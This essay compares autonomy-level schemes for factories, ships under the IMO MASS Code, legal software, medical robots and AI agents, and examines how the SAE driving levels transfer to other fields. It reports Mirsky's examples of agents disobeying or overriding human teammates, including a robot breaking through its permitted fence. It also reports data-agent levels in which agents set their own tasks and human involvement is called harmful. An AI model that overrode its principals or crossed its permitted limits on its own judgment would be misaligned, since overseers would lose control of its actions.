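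Meeting all the conditions doesn't prove that a scheme is the best one. Nickerson and colleagues don't think anyone can define a best taxonomy, and they expect different stopping conditions to produce somewhat different results. They offer only one sufficient test of usefulness, that other people use the taxonomy, and they concede that this test is circular.

### Two scales for factory work

Researchers were building scales for single domains well before this method existed. In *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, Frohm, Lindström and colleagues (2008) wanted a systematic way to change the level of automation in factories where people and machines share the work. They reviewed definitions and scales from many scientific and industrial fields and concluded that manufacturing needs two separate variables, one physical or mechanical and the other concerned with thinking and information.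 Each has a seven-step scale, so a task gets two grades, with 49 possible combinations.

The second scale tracks how workers know what to do. For example, a factory might install a screen that shows an assembler which bolt to tighten next and warns about a missed one. The assembler still uses an ordinary wrench, so a scale for physical automation alone would record no change, even though the assembler now makes far fewer decisions. Conversely, a machinist may run a powerful machine but choose all its settings from experience. That work would get a high physical grade and a low information grade.

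The two grades also suggest different remedies. If workers are straining their backs, the factory should look at the physical scale. If they keep fitting the wrong part, better instructions or automatic checks are more likely to help than a stronger machine, which may only speed up the same mistake. Sheridan's ten levels would be of limited use here because they concern options, approvals and reports, and do not distinguish a hand wrench from a powered one.

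The scales aren't completely independent in practice. Frohm's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Levels of Automation in Production Systems*, points out that computers control most automated physical tasks. A high physical grade therefore often comes with a high information grade, so some of the 49 combinations are probably rare. Separate scales are likely to be most informative where people still do much of the work.

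Frohm also concluded that both scales can be applied to real production tasks with a measurement method called DYNAMO. Many schemes lack this support. However, the conclusion doesn't establish that two people grading the same workstation would agree, or that a factory makes better decisions with two scales than with one.

### Four degrees for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, needed a classification for a different purpose. It wanted to know which of its safety rules, developed for ships with crews, would obstruct or fail to cover ships that can operate without people. The class societies, which inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards, had a similar problem. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from their international association, IACS, reports that a 2017 review found 191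 IACS resolutions that required a human presence on board.

In May 2018 the IMO began a "regulatory scoping exercise", a review of its treaties and codes. To organize the review, the IMO (2018) defined four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate and control the ship, with some automation and decision support.
2. People at another location control the ship, and there are seafarers on board.
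3. People at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees mix two questions: who controls the ship, and whether any crew are aboard. Separating the questions gives a small grid:

| Who controls the ship | Crew aboard | No crew aboard |
|---|---|---|
| People on the ship | Degree 1 | Impossible |
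| People elsewhere | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
| The ship's own system | Degree 4 | Degree 4 |

The presence of a crew separates Degree 2 from Degree 3 but makes no difference at Degree 4. A ship that navigates by itself is at Degree 4 whether it has engineers aboard to maintain its machinery or no one aboard at all.

The sequence is also a poor guide to how much the machine does, because only Degree 4 requires it to take over the decisions. The only change from Degree 1 to Degree 2 may be that the person in control sits in an office instead of on the bridge. Degree 3 removes the crew, but that person may still be steering by hand from the shore, so a Degree 3 ship can have less automation than a Degree 1 ship with a good automatic navigation system.

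The IMO said that the degrees weren't a hierarchy and that a ship could operate at more than one during a single voyage. But as with the SAE levels, a numbered list that ends in "fully autonomous" makes such a warning easy to forget.

### How the degrees served the review

Mixing the questions of control and crew made some sense for reviewing old rules. One of the first rules the IMO chose for testing its method requires every ship to have plans for recovering people from the water. That rule depends most on whether anyone is aboard to carry out the plan. Another candidate rule concerned visibility from the navigation bridge, where it matters more whether the person navigating is on the bridge. A reviewer had to consider both control and crew, and four typical ships were a convenient way to do so.

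The exercise finished in May 2021. The IMO's main conclusion was that, because the same gaps appeared in so many treaties, it would be better to deal with maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) in one new instrument, possibly called a "MASS Code".

The degrees worked less well as shared definitions. The review relied on countries that volunteered to examine particular treaties, and IACS (2021) noted in comments to the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee that these countries had developed their own assumptions and interpretations. Two countries could therefore have different ships in mind when examining rules for the same degree.

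IACS, the class societies' association, recommended re-evaluating the degrees by focusing on the functions or tasks a ship carries out autonomously. The IMO would then write requirements for each function in which a system replaces a person or a remote operator replaces someone on board. This suited the class societies, whose inspectors have to test particular systems, such as navigation or fire detection, rather than a general category like "Degree 3".

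IACS also suggested defining a ship's autonomy by how people and technology divide each of four phases: awareness of the situation, analysis of alternatives, decision and action. These phases are very close to the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that TRL adapted for construction. Evidently, some distinctions from generic scales can be useful even to people who are writing new rules for one domain.

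### From degrees to functions

The IMO adopted the MASS Code at its meeting of May 13 to 22, 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes it as a voluntary code for cargo ships, in effect from July 1, 2026. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a class society's summary, adds that the Code applies to individual autonomous or remote functions even when crew on board perform others.

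Commentators disagree about whether the MASS Code keeps the four degrees. In *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, written for the shipping news site gCaptain, Morgan (2026) said that the Code covers all four and described each one. In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, Shahbakhsh (2026) argued that the Code had moved on from them and that a ship shouldn't be assigned a single degree.

The draft MASS Code supports Shahbakhsh. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and IACS, 2026), submitted in February, reproduces the draft with proposed corrections. The draft's chapter of definitions has 47 entries, but none for Degrees 1 to 4, and the chapters on certificates, approval, risk assessment and operation don't use those degrees either. The draft defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a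 varying degree", but doesn't list the degrees.

The committee may have restored the degrees before adopting the Code in May, but neither the IMO's announcement nor DNV's summary suggests that it did. DNV's point about individual functions also matches the draft.

Morgan's account probably reflects the Code's history. In 2021 the IMO called for an instrument "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". A code can cover ships of all four kinds without using the degrees to classify them. Even so, it is doubtful that the Code covers every Degree 1 ship. According to a bracketed passage in the draft that was still open for discussion, enhanced automation alone doesn't make a ship a MASS. A conventional ship with a few automated aids might therefore fall outside the Code.

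### What replaced the degrees

The draft requires a description of the ship's "modes of operation" instead of a degree. The ship's owner or designer has to list which functions are autonomous or remote, which people or software control them, who supervises them, where those people or systems are, and which other systems and staff take part. This list separates who controls a function from where they are located, which the four degrees combined.

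A cargo ship's own system might navigate on the open sea while an operator on shore supervises. Near the port, the operator would take direct control. Engineers on board would look after the engine throughout. Under the old scheme, the ship would have features of Degrees 1, 2 and 4 on one trip. A description by function can record all this without contradiction, including the conditions for changing between modes.

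The draft also has two layers of operating limits. Each autonomous or remote function has its own operational design domain (ODD), and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". If fog takes a camera system outside its ODD but the ship can still operate safely within its envelope, for example by using radar, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If the ship leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state its designers defined in advance. SAE International grades one driving feature at a time and has no comparable second layer. Ships need the second layer because many functions run together, and losing one at sea needn't end the voyage.

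The change to functions didn't remove every difficulty. The draft defines an autonomous process as one that automation can control without human assistance under certain conditions. But the crew responsible for the ship, on board or ashore, must always be able and prepared to take over, and a human master remains responsible. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees an apparent contradiction here and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

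The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a system can work without assistance while someone stands by, as at SAE's Level 3. Friedman is right, though, that readers can learn little from the word "autonomous" in the Code about how much human attention a function still needs. They have to look at the description of who supervises the function and how.

### What a fresh start costs

As these two cases show, the main benefit of starting with the domain is that the scale can fit the work done there. Frohm and colleagues could give physical work a separate scale, and the IMO could center its scheme on remote control, although remote assistance has a minor place in the SAE levels. Neither had to define a "driver" for an assembly line or a container ship.

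The IMO borrowed nothing from the car levels, but its degrees still had design errors. The categories overlapped, and their numbered order didn't track the machine's share of the work. Nickerson and colleagues' method might have exposed both problems early. Asking which single property separates all four degrees would have shown that they depend on two properties, and checking that each ship fits only one degree would have turned up an exception, a ship with autonomous navigation and a working crew. The IMO would not necessarily have had to change the degrees for its first reading of the rules, for which they were adequate, but it would have known to replace them before anyone used them to write new rules.

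That replacement took a long time. The IMO published the degrees in 2018, agreed on terms such as "modes of operation" in June 2023, and adopted the Code in 2026. IACS records original targets of 2025 for a voluntary code and 2028 for a mandatory one, which is now due to take effect in 2032 at the earliest. Most of this work concerned fire protection, training, certificates and other safety matters, so the classification can't explain the whole delay. A company writing levels for its own software would be much faster. Even so, Frohm's list of publications includes a 2005 paper on parallel levels of automation in manufacturing and a 2007 paper on validating the measurement method, so a pair of scales for factories took at least three years to reach its 2008 form.

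A new scheme also needs testing, because it has no record of use. The IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which, according to DNV, it will collect operational data from ships that use the voluntary Code. The results should inform the mandatory version, but the IMO can adopt that version before the phase is complete. Smaller organizations can rarely collect data on that scale and may have to rely on a few trial users.

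A domain-specific scheme also makes comparison harder. A factory task with grades of 3 and 5 has no obvious equivalent on the SAE scale, and one written description of a ship's modes of operation can't be ranked against another. Results from older studies that sorted ships by degree can't be converted directly to a scheme based on functions, because a ship's degree doesn't show which functions were autonomous. People may also keep using the old labels, as Morgan did in an article about the Code, which had dropped them.

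## Transferring a scale from another domain

A designer who transfers a scale from another domain, usually the SAE levels for driving, gets the number of levels, their order and often their names ready-made. The designer still has to understand what each part of the scale does in its original field and find something in the target domain that can serve the same purpose.

### What a transfer has to translate

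Suppose a legal aid office wants to grade programs that help tenants challenge a rent increase. It needs counterparts for six parts of the SAE levels:

| Part | In driving | In a rent dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving in traffic, without choosing the destination | Running the case, without deciding whether to bring it |
| Subtasks | Steering, speed, detection and response | Collecting documents, legal research, drafting, negotiating |
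| Conditions of use | Roads, weather, speed, region | City, type of lease, size of the claim |
| Fallback | A person takes over, or the car stops safely | A lawyer takes over, or the program requests a delay |
| Human role | Driver, fallback-ready user, passenger | Lawyer, lawyer on call, client |
| Top level | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Every rent dispute a competent lawyer could handle |

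The fallback is the hardest part to translate. A car can usually make a bad situation safer by stopping, but a program that stops work two days before a filing deadline may lose the tenant's case. A lawyer who takes over has to read the file first, so a few seconds' warning would be useless. The program's user also can't be the fallback, as a driver can, because most tenants can't do a lawyer's job.

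The boundary of the task matters too. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) applies the SAE levels to computer systems that can revise parts of their own operation. It keeps SAE's rule that people choose the destination at every level, so people should set a computer system's service targets. People also define a set of limits as the counterpart of the operational design domain (ODD). The counterpart of the fallback is a backup that engineers have already verified and deploy together with the optimized version, so that the worst case of the combination is the same as that of the backup.

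### From two legal levels to seven

Eliot explains his transfer to legal reasoning in unusual detail, including why it has seven levels when SAE has six. He starts with the smallest possible scale and adds a level whenever he finds a reason for one:

1. Two levels are the minimum, one for no legal reasoning by the system and one for some.
2. A third level, for full legal reasoning, gives the scale a top.
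3. A fourth covers superhuman legal reasoning, in case AI ever surpasses people.
4. A fifth separates everyday automation from autonomy, because a scale that mixes them invites confusion and misuse.
5. A sixth comes from dividing everyday automation into simple and advanced.
6. Finally, he adds a level for autonomy within one area of law, and a semi-autonomous level for the gray area between ordinary automation and autonomy.

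The last step should produce eight levels, unless one of the two additions replaces the existing level for "some" autonomy. Eliot doesn't explain which one does. He knows that people object to semi-autonomous levels as a slippery middle ground that vendors can exploit, but he thinks leaving out the gray area would be worse.

These are the levels he ends up with:

| Level | Name | Examples | Status in 2020 |
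|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in everyday language, machine learning that predicts case outcomes | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
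| 4 | Domain autonomous | A system versed in one legal domain | None yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | A system versed in all legal domains | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | A system that exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

The status column is now too old to cite as a description of today's legal software. Eliot filled it in two years before the release of ChatGPT, and he expected it to change while the other columns stayed the same.

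Adding levels one at a time has an advantage over copying SAE's six, because each level must be justified. But Eliot uses different criteria for different levels. Levels 1 and 2 differ in how sophisticated the software is, Levels 4 and 5 in how much of the law it covers, and Levels 5 and 6 in how well it reasons. The SAE levels combine two properties, roles and conditions, while Eliot's combine at least three, of which the division of work between lawyer and machine is the least clear.

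He also defends his choice of seven levels with the psychologist George Miller's rule of thumb, the "magical number seven, plus or minus two", but that rule would support five or nine levels equally well.

### What Eliot kept, added and dropped

Eliot kept SAE's low-to-high order, its combination of names and numbers, and its ban on fractional levels. He also kept the numbering from zero, since people readily understand zero as no automation. He admits this has a small drawback, since someone who sees a Level 6 may assume there are six levels.

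Eliot's most important borrowing from SAE is the operational design domain (ODD). A Level 4 system reasons by itself within a limited area of law, and Level 5 removes the limit, as SAE's Level 5 does for roads and weather. But Eliot uses the idea only at Level 4, while SAE's features have an ODD at Levels 1 to 4. A Level 2 legal program might predict the outcomes of tax appeals well and those of custody disputes badly, but Eliot's scheme doesn't require its vendor to state which cases it suits.

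The superhuman level is new. Eliot calls it a placeholder and does not predict that AI will reach it. This level is defined by ability, while autonomy levels are supposed to describe who does the work. A program might find relevant precedents better than any lawyer and still leave every decision to a lawyer. It would belong near Level 6 by ability but at Level 1 or 2 by role. A separate scale for ability would avoid this conflict.

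Eliot dropped SAE's subtasks, though he had a good basis for replacing them. He quotes a model definition of legal practice from the American Bar Association that lists four activities: advising people on their rights, preparing legal documents, representing people before a court or similar body, and negotiating. He uses this list only to explain what legal reasoning covers, then widens the scope to include judges and jurors, which makes the task much harder to divide between a person and a machine. Unlike driving, which has one driver, a trial involves lawyers, judges and jurors doing different jobs, and a program could take over part of any of those jobs.

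Eliot also dropped the fallback, which separates SAE's Levels 3 and 4, without giving a reason. In his scheme, Level 3 is semi-autonomous and Level 4 is autonomous within a domain, but neither definition specifies who steps in. Suppose a Level 4 program is handling a rent dispute when the landlord files for bankruptcy, which brings in an area of law outside the program's domain. The tenant can't tell from the program's level whether it will detect the problem, whether a lawyer is on call, or whether the tenant has to find one.

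### Where the legal levels are hard to apply

Level 4 depends on legal domains, but lawyers have no agreed list of them. Eliot offers two possible lists, one of 21 areas of law, from animal law to tax law, and another of 14 kinds of work, such as legal research and contracts. Intellectual property appears on both. He asks whether case management for real estate law is a domain or a subdomain, and notes that a vendor could keep subdividing until it reached a specialty so narrow that autonomy would be trivial.

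Eliot's defense is that SAE doesn't fix the parameters of the ODD either, and people use its levels anyway. He has a point, since SAE lets manufacturers describe their own conditions. But a car or its maker can check most of those conditions, such as speed, rain or a position on a map. The category of a legal problem can be disputed. If a company fires an engineer and claims ownership of her invention, the case might belong to employment law, intellectual property law or both. A Level 4 claim would mean more if the vendor had to describe its limits in checkable terms, such as the country, the type of document, the largest sum at stake and the events that end the program's authority.

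Eliot's examples at Levels 2 and 3 cause a different problem because they are mostly AI techniques. He lists machine learning at both levels, language processing at Level 2, and knowledge-based systems and deep learning at Level 3. Yet he says he won't tie the levels to particular techniques, because techniques change, and he quotes Sifakis's view that autonomy depends on what a system does and not on how it works. A rater who relied on these examples could put a chatbot at Level 3 because it uses deep learning, even if a lawyer checks its every sentence. A buyer couldn't learn from that rating how much work the lawyer still has to do.

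For now, raters should use a "reasonableness test" to tell one level from the next, following the overall spirit of the levels. Eliot expects vendors to argue for Level 2 when their products belong at Level 1, and he suggests two remedies. Someone could list every legal technology that belongs at each level, or a standards body could certify vendors' claims. The list would need constant updating, and the standards body would still need criteria for assigning levels.

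Eliot is too pessimistic about the SAE scale he adapted when he treats the problem as common to autonomy levels in general. Raters can misclassify driving features, but SAE gives them concrete questions about who steers, who watches the road and who takes over. Similar questions would work in law, such as whether a lawyer reads every document before it goes out and whether the program decides when to ask for help. Without them, the scheme does little to expose misleading claims by vendors, which was one of Eliot's main goals.

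It is also unclear what a level describes. Eliot wants people to grade the tasks in a law office separately, so one office can have work at Levels 0, 1 and 2 at the same time. But he also argues that a task done by hand isn't at Level 0 if software for it exists and the office has chosen not to use it, because the levels should describe the general state of the technology. That would suit a researcher tracking the field's progress, but a buyer needs to know what one product does in one office.

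Eliot presents his scheme as a draft and leaves many of these questions to later research. He lists ten qualities that a good set of levels should have, including clear differences between levels and resistance to misuse. He hopes his discussion shows that the scheme has all ten, but it doesn't show that the scheme has those two.

### Did SAE invite other fields to reuse its levels?

One of J3016's guiding principles is to "be useful across disciplines, including engineering, law, media, public discourse". Eliot takes this as a sign that SAE foresaw other fields, including law, reusing its levels.

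SAE probably had a narrower aim, which was for engineers, lawyers and journalists to use the same terms for driving automation. The standard's full title restricts it to on-road motor vehicles, and "public discourse" isn't a field for which anyone would write autonomy levels. A lawyer who argues about a crash involving a Level 3 car is using the standard across disciplines in this sense.

The misreading doesn't make the transfer illegitimate, since nobody needs SAE's encouragement to borrow its structure, but it does remove one of Eliot's reasons for choosing the SAE levels. Another of his reasons is that people around the world accept them as a "gold standard", which is evidence that they are useful for cars. His strongest reason is the ODD, which suits a field with as many specialties as law.

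### Medical robots and virtual assistants

Eliot's example of an earlier transfer is *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial that Western University (2017) traced to a meeting of computer scientists, engineers, doctors and regulators. Yang and colleagues noted that road vehicles had defined levels while medical robots had none, and offered six levels "to stimulate discussions". According to The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017), such levels would help regulators decide how much testing a robot needs before it operates on people.

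The levels, as Eliot quotes them, are:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows its user's commands, as a remotely operated robot or a prosthesis does.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the robot gives mechanical guidance or help while a person keeps continuous control.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot performs specific tasks by itself after a person starts them.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot works out strategies, and a person chooses or approves one.
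- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation.

The top three levels of the medical robot scale have the same names as SAE's, but people's roles at those levels differ. At SAE's Level 3, the car drives and a person stands by in case the car signals for help. At Level 3 of the medical scale, a person makes a choice before the robot acts. This is closer to the middle of Sheridan's ten-point scale, where the computer suggests an action and a person approves it. The difference is greater at Level 4, where a car needs no supervision but a doctor still watches a medical robot.

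This change makes sense because a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through an operation, so a doctor's presence is a reasonable substitute for pulling over. But a hospital manager who knows the levels from cars might conclude that a Level 4 robot can work alone.

The medical levels also have no ODD. Yang and colleagues say that context of use matters, but the definitions don't include it, apart from the "specific tasks" of Level 2. Suppose a robot could perform complete cataract operations without help, but no other kind of surgery. It would fit the wording of Level 5 because it performs an entire operation, but on a scale with an ODD it would be at Level 4.

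Eliot's next example is a seven-level scale for virtual assistants by Galdon, Hall and Wang, in *Designing trust in virtual assistants*. Some of its level names, such as "conditional autonomy", also resemble SAE's, but Galdon and colleagues built on Sheridan's work. They therefore adapted a generic scale, and their adaptation is more finished than the proposals to adapt Sheridan's levels to driving. They wanted an odd number of levels so that the scale would have a neutral midpoint, and they chose seven because they thought ten would overlap and five would be too few. The user takes the initiative below the midpoint, and the assistant takes it above.

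### Data agents

Several groups have since transferred the SAE levels to AI agents. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so for programs that use language models to manage, clean and analyze data. Companies were using the name "data agent" for everything from simple question-answering tools to systems that organize whole projects. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the earlier confusion over "self-driving", which they credit the SAE levels with resolving.

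At Level 1, the agent answers questions and suggests code, which a person runs and checks. At Level 2, it can work directly with databases and other tools, but only within a pipeline, or series of steps, designed by people. At Level 3, it designs the pipeline itself under supervision. At Level 4, it works unsupervised and looks for problems to solve, and at Level 5, it invents new methods.

Zhu and colleagues also write the higher levels as formulas. In slightly simplified form, T is the task, D the data, E the software environment, M the language models, P the pipeline and O the output:

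- Level 3: design(T, D, E, M) → P, then execute(P, D, E, M) → O
- Level 4: discover(D, E, M) → T′, then design and execute as before, with T′ in place of T
- Level 5: discover(D, E, M) → T′, then innovate(T′, D, E, M) → Φ, then Φ(T′, D, E, M) → O

Φ is a new method, such as an algorithm the agent has invented. In the formulas, a person gives the agent the task T through Level 3, and the agent produces T itself from Level 4 on. This change is easy to miss in the descriptions. In one example, the agent notices that customers are switching from monthly subscriptions to outright purchases and starts to investigate why without being asked. In driving terms, the agent now chooses the destination, which SAE leaves to people at every level.

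One could defend this by treating "look after our data" as the destination and the problems the agent finds as events along the way. That works when the problem is a slow database that needs a new index, but less well when the agent decides which business questions are worth investigating, because that choice depends on what the company wants.

The levels also have no ODD. Instead, agents should handle more kinds of work at higher levels, so a Level 3 agent should cover a wide range of tasks across data management, preparation and analysis. A narrow agent that works alone therefore doesn't clearly fit any level. For example, a program that tunes one company's database every night could be Level 2 because its task is narrow, or Level 4 because nobody supervises it. SAE avoids this problem by allowing a shuttle on an enclosed track to qualify as Level 4.

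*Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial based on the survey, lists "defining safe operating regions" among the field's open challenges. Such regions would be a natural replacement for the ODD, and a vendor could state them beside a product's level without changing the levels.

The scale also has no replacement for the fallback. People supervise at Level 3, but no rule covers what happens when a Level 4 agent reaches the limit of its abilities. Zhu and colleagues wanted their levels to settle whether the user or the vendor is responsible when an agent leaks data or produces a misleading analysis. But they write that people delegate "full responsibility" to the agent at Level 4, which leaves open whether the user or the vendor pays when a company suffers a loss.

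### Software engineering agents

Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, set a driving parallel beside each of their six levels. Their levels grade how broad an instruction an agent can handle:

| Level | What the agent receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; a person types the code | Nothing |
| 1 | A developer's immediate editing intent | The next few words or symbols of code |
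| 2 | One planned change, such as a description of a function | A block of code |
| 3 | A technical goal, such as "add a caching layer" | A detailed plan of changes |
| 4 | A broad mandate in one domain, such as keeping a payment service reliable | A list of technical goals |
| 5 | A general mandate, such as making all systems robust | Mandates for particular domains, including unfamiliar ones |

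From Level 3 up, each agent's output is the input for an agent one level down. A Level 4 agent writes goals for Level 3 agents, which plan changes for Level 2 agents. Raters can examine both the instruction and the output, so they have a much clearer question to answer than under Eliot's reasonableness test.

The levels reveal less about how much people are involved. A Level 3 agent carries out a plan that it devised alone or with human guidance, so two agents at that level can need very different amounts of attention. Hassan and colleagues mention the driver who must be ready to intervene at SAE's Level 3, but their definition for software includes no equivalent role. Their proposal describes a suitable one elsewhere, where an agent that needs human expertise sends a document called a "Consultation Request Pack" to a person, whose answer is recorded. Including that document in the definition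 of Level 3 would have completed the transfer.

They replace the ODD with a "technical domain", which can be either a set of technologies or a quality such as security. A set of technologies works much like an ODD because it specifies where a program can operate, as when a program builds web pages with particular tools. A quality narrows the task instead, so an agent that handles only security, in every kind of software, is like a car that can brake on any road but can't steer.

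### Agents in general

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define autonomy levels for AI agents of every kind. According to *Defining AI Agents*, they adapted these from SAE's levels. They grade an agent's generality and the complexity of its goals on separate scales. The generality scale runs from specialists in one task to agents that can move between fields.

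This arrangement resolves the puzzle of the nightly database program, which can have high autonomy and low generality. Generality is less informative than an ODD, though, because it records only how many kinds of work an agent can do. A user also needs to know the conditions under which the agent does each kind well.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also extends the driving levels to agents in general, but stays closer to SAE on conditions and fallback. Its Level 3 example is a surgical robot that can stitch a wound by itself but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At Level 4, a warehouse robot works on its own inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it. At Level 5, a digital farm adviser decides when to plant, irrigate and harvest, instructs the machinery and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

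Mirsky considers when an agent should disobey its human teammates, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step in front of a car. At Level 3, a disobedient agent temporarily takes control from the person, which Mirsky calls the exact opposite of a car handing control to its driver. At Level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

An ODD marks where a system can work properly, so a car that leaves it needs a fallback. The fence instead marks where the robot is allowed to go, though the robot may be able to work just as well outside it. A designer who writes "conditions of use" into a scheme should decide which kind of limit is meant, because a robot may still be competent after crossing a limit of permission for a good reason, but not after crossing a limit of competence.

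### Information systems

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes five levels, from 0 to 4, for the software that runs a large organization. The levels draw on earlier work about software made of many small services, and their criteria are modeled on the SAE levels. Goujon calls the transfer "not mechanical" and names a substitute for each of the two parts that other designers tend to lose.

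The "validity domain" of a company policy replaces the ODD. An agent may act only where a human-approved policy applies. At Level 2, the system recommends actions from a fixed list and a person decides. At Level 3, it carries out low- or moderate-importance actions without continuous supervision and refers anything outside its domain to people. At Level 4, it also carries out high-importance actions, still within a bounded domain. The scale ends there, with no level for unlimited conditions.

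A return to an earlier, stable state replaces the fallback. If an agent changes a server's settings and the online store slows down, the system restores the old settings. For software, this can be better than stopping, since a stopped store earns nothing. The weakness is that some actions, such as leaking a password, can't be undone. Goujon responds that agents must never take an irreversible action by themselves, however minor.

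Goujon also adapts the human role more carefully than most. A Level 3 car has one fallback-ready user, but a company may have hundreds of agents that refer problems to the same few people. Goujon's Level 3 therefore requires a team large enough to handle the expected number of referrals, however capable the agents are.

All of this is a design on paper. Goujon reports no tests, and the requirement that agents' actions be reversible within five minutes is a target. As a translation of the SAE levels, it is still the most complete of the schemes compared here:

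| Scheme | In place of the ODD | In place of the fallback | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliot: legal reasoning | Legal domain, at Level 4 only | None | Superhuman legal reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues: medical robots | None | None; a doctor supervises at Level 4 | A whole operation |
| Zhu and colleagues: data agents | None; range of tasks grows with the level | None; a person supervises at Level 3 | Invention of new methods |
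| Hassan and colleagues: software engineering | Technologies or a quality, at Level 4 | None in the definitions | Any technical domain |
| Mirsky: agents in general | Constraints, such as a fenced site | A person takes over at Level 3 and can override at Level 4 | All conditions, no oversight |
| Goujon: information systems | Validity domain of a policy | Return to a stable state | Important actions in a bounded domain |

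### When "full autonomy" starts to mean invention

In the schemes for medical robots and for agents in general, full autonomy means that the system needs no human help. Hassan and colleagues reserve their top level for agents that can work in any technical domain, which is similar to how SAE's top level removes the ODD limit. Eliot's Level 5 likewise covers all of law, and he puts superhuman ability in a separate level above it.

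The data agent scale changes meaning between Levels 4 and 5. A Level 4 agent already works without supervision or instructions, so there is no human help left to remove, and there is no ODD to remove either. Zhu and colleagues instead define Level 5 by the agent's ability to devise new theories, algorithms or kinds of chart when existing ones fall short. They suggest that human involvement could be harmful at that level.

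An agent's ability to invent methods is separate from how closely it is supervised. An agent that ran all of a company's data work unsupervised for years, using textbook methods, would stay at Level 4. An agent that invented a better way to sample data while a statistician approved every step would have the ability that defines Level 5 and the supervision that defines Level 3.

A regulator who used this scale to decide which agents need oversight would be misled about both agents. The first could do more damage because nobody would catch its mistakes, but the second fits the top level better. The regulator would do better to end the autonomy scale at Level 4 and record separately whether an agent can invent new methods.

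## Finding assumptions inherited from the starting scheme

An inherited assumption is a feature that a scheme takes from its source scheme and not from study of the target domain. One example is the level names that medical robots share with cars. Many inherited assumptions are harmless, such as numbering the levels from zero. An inherited assumption counts as contamination if it doesn't hold in the target domain and makes the scheme worse there.

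### The contamination argument

Eliot warns that a starting point can spoil the result, but he doesn't set out the reasoning in steps. It could go like this:

1. A designer who starts from an existing scheme keeps its features unless something prompts a change.
2. Some of those features suit the source scheme's field because of particular facts about that field.
3. Some of those facts are false in the target domain.
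4. Nothing will prompt the designer to change every feature that depends on them.
5. So the finished scheme will probably contain features that don't fit, some of which a different start would have avoided.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to accept. A car has one driver's seat, so a scale for cars can refer to "the driver", but an accounts department may have six people. Premises 1 and 4 are claims about how designers behave, and they need evidence.

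The conclusion seems to clash with Eliot's other claim, that the route doesn't matter as long as the final scheme suits its domain. They can both be true. If one designer reworks the SAE levels, another starts from scratch, and they arrive at the same wording, their schemes are equally good. But the starting point can still affect how likely a designer is to arrive at good wording. Designers therefore have reason to think about where they start, even though a finished scheme should be judged only on its content.

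A feature isn't wrong just because it came from another domain. TRL took the fallback from the SAE levels, and it works on a building site, where somebody or something still has to stop a machine when the ground gives way. Rejecting the fallback because it came from cars would have made the framework worse. A critic who objects to an inherited feature has to name the fact about the target domain that it conflicts with.

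The objection is right, but the risk remains because copied features tend to get less scrutiny. A designer who invents a level at which a person takes over on request has to decide who that person is, how much warning they need and how they will find out what has happened. One who copies SAE's Level 3 may never make those decisions, because the definition is already written and sounds sensible. Inherited features are therefore worth checking for faults, though they won't necessarily have any.

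Writing a new scale from scratch only partly protects against inherited assumptions. Anyone who writes autonomy levels today has probably seen SAE's, and may copy them from memory. The IMO's four degrees for ships didn't come from the car levels, yet they also formed a numbered list that ended in full autonomy. Unrecorded borrowing is harder to find because reviewers may not know to compare the new scale with its source, as they can when a scale is openly transferred.

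### Evidence from design experiments

Premise 1 resembles a finding from product design research. In 1991, Jansson and Smith reported that designers who see an example tend to repeat its features, an effect they called design fixation. Student designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also got a picture of an existing solution.

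The experimenters counted the features that the students' designs shared with the picture. For the bicycle rack, they looked for suction cups, railings for the tires and mounting on top of the car. According to notes on the study in *Design fixation*, from the Chinese mind-map-sharing site 导图社区, 31 students worked on the measuring cup, 16 with an example and 15 without. Students who saw an example repeated more of its features, including obvious flaws, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular features.

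Later results are more mixed. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with designers from several disciplines and with other pictures. They found clear fixation only when both the discipline and the picture matched the original study. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel.

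University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes research in which new engineers working alone tended to stick to their first idea, even without an example. A designer who creates a scale from scratch could likewise settle on the first set of levels that seems reasonable.

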